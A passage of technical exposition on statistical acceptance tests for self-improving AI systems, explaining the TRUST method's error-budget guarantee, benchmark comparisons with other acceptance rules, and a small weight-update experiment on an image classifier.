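Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, offer a weaker promise in order to accept more updates. Their method, TRUST, doesn't try to prevent every false acceptance. It limits the expected share of accepted updates that lose more than a tolerable amount. Each round works as follows:

1. A language model proposes a change to the current system.
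2. TRUST sets a level α for the test by spending part of an error budget. By default it spends an equal share in each remaining round, but a language model can adjust the share after reading the proposal and the earlier results. Each past acceptance allows a higher level.
3. The old and new systems attempt tasks drawn at random from a fixed pool, and each result changes a running measure of evidence that starts at 1.
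4. TRUST accepts the change as soon as the evidence reaches 1/α, and keeps the old system if the round's tasks run out first.

The evidence works like a gambler's capital, starting at 1. Suppose the tolerance is 10 points and the gambler bets a tenth of the capital on each task. The capital is multiplied by about 1.122 if only the new system succeeds, 1.011 if both get the same score, and 0.9 if only the old one succeeds. If only the old system succeeds on 10% of tasks and the two score the same on the rest, the new system is exactly 10 points worse. The average multiplier is then 0.9 × 1.011 + 0.1 × 0.9, which is 1 before rounding. The capital doesn't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100. This limit still holds when TRUST checks after every task and stops as soon as it can.

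The theorem follows from how TRUST deducts from its budget. If R updates have already passed, a bad update accepted next makes up at most 1/(R + 1) of the accepted updates. A bad update is accepted with probability at most α, so it adds at most α/(R + 1) to the expected share of bad updates among those accepted, which is the amount TRUST deducts. The expected share therefore can't exceed the initial budget. The guarantee holds even if the language model makes a poor adjustment, though this can waste the budget.

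With the default setting, the guarantee assumes that a bad update's measured change in score on tasks reused from earlier rounds will look at most two points better than the tolerance allows. TRUST compensates by making the test slightly harder to pass. Gao and colleagues cannot determine the right size of this correction from data. On one benchmark, 23% of updates accepted without the correction brought no improvement, compared with 10% at the default setting and none at three times the default.

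The tests of TRUST covered two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark, with two language models and five 30-round runs of each combination. The pool had 200 tasks, and the results were measured on another 300. The table gives averages over the six combinations of benchmark and model. "Largest drop" is the biggest fall from any earlier score during a run.

| Acceptance rule | Final gain | Accepted updates with no improvement | Largest drop |
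|---|---|---|---|
| Keep whatever scores higher | 23.6 points | 45.59% | 4.963 points |
| *PACE* | 22.4 points | 1.11% | 0.01 points |
| Statistical Gödel Machine | 2.8 points | 0% | 0 points |
| TRUST | 24.8 points | 2.78% | 0.047 points |

The Statistical Gödel Machine had no failures because it accepted almost no updates. The version in the table accepted three in 30 runs, and another version accepted none. With only 200 tasks, controlling the chance of any false acceptance allows little progress. *PACE*, which controls errors only within each round, was about as safe as TRUST and gained slightly less.

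TRUST's record is far better than its theorem guarantees. The team set the budget at 30% and the tolerance at 10 points, so if a run accepted ten updates, an average of three could each have lost 10 points or more without violating the guarantee. The measurements are also noisy. If two systems differ on 10% of tasks, a comparison on 300 tasks has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so some updates counted as no improvement may have brought a small one, and some counted as improvements may have brought none.

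### From prompts to weights

TRUST edited prompts, tools and other software around a language model, and left the model's weights unchanged. Hamm and Zhang's loop edited only prompts. But the mathematics of an acceptance test doesn't depend on what changed, because the gambler's average multiplier depends only on the scores of two systems that were fixed before the tasks were drawn. The test would have the same chance of wrongly accepting new weights whether they came from training on majority answers, from a teacher with a hint or from random noise. The impossibility theorem for linear classifiers also applies however a method finds its new weights, but it covers only methods that lack the labels an acceptance test uses.

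Wu and colleagues did apply their test to new weights, in a short experiment with an image classifier. The classifier trained on labelled photographs, so this was not self-training. In each of two rounds, they trained three copies of the current model at different learning rates and submitted the best one to a test on 25,000 random draws from a pool of about 50,000 images:

| | First candidate | Second candidate |
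|---|---|---|
| Gain on development images | 11.69 points | 0.43 points |
| Only the new model right | 3,941 draws | 401 draws |
| Only the old model right | 954 draws | 405 draws |
| Decision | accepted | rejected |

On a separate set of 12,804 images, the first update raised accuracy from 65.36% to 77.35%. The second candidate scored 77.39%, almost the same as the model it would have replaced. A rule that accepted any candidate with a gain on the development images would have accepted this one, with little benefit or harm. Two tests are too few to measure how often the method is wrong.

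Running both models on the test images took about 32 seconds per candidate, while training took about four hours. For self-training, labels are likely to be a greater constraint than computing time, because if testing the updates requires thousands of labelled tasks, those tasks could also have been used for training.
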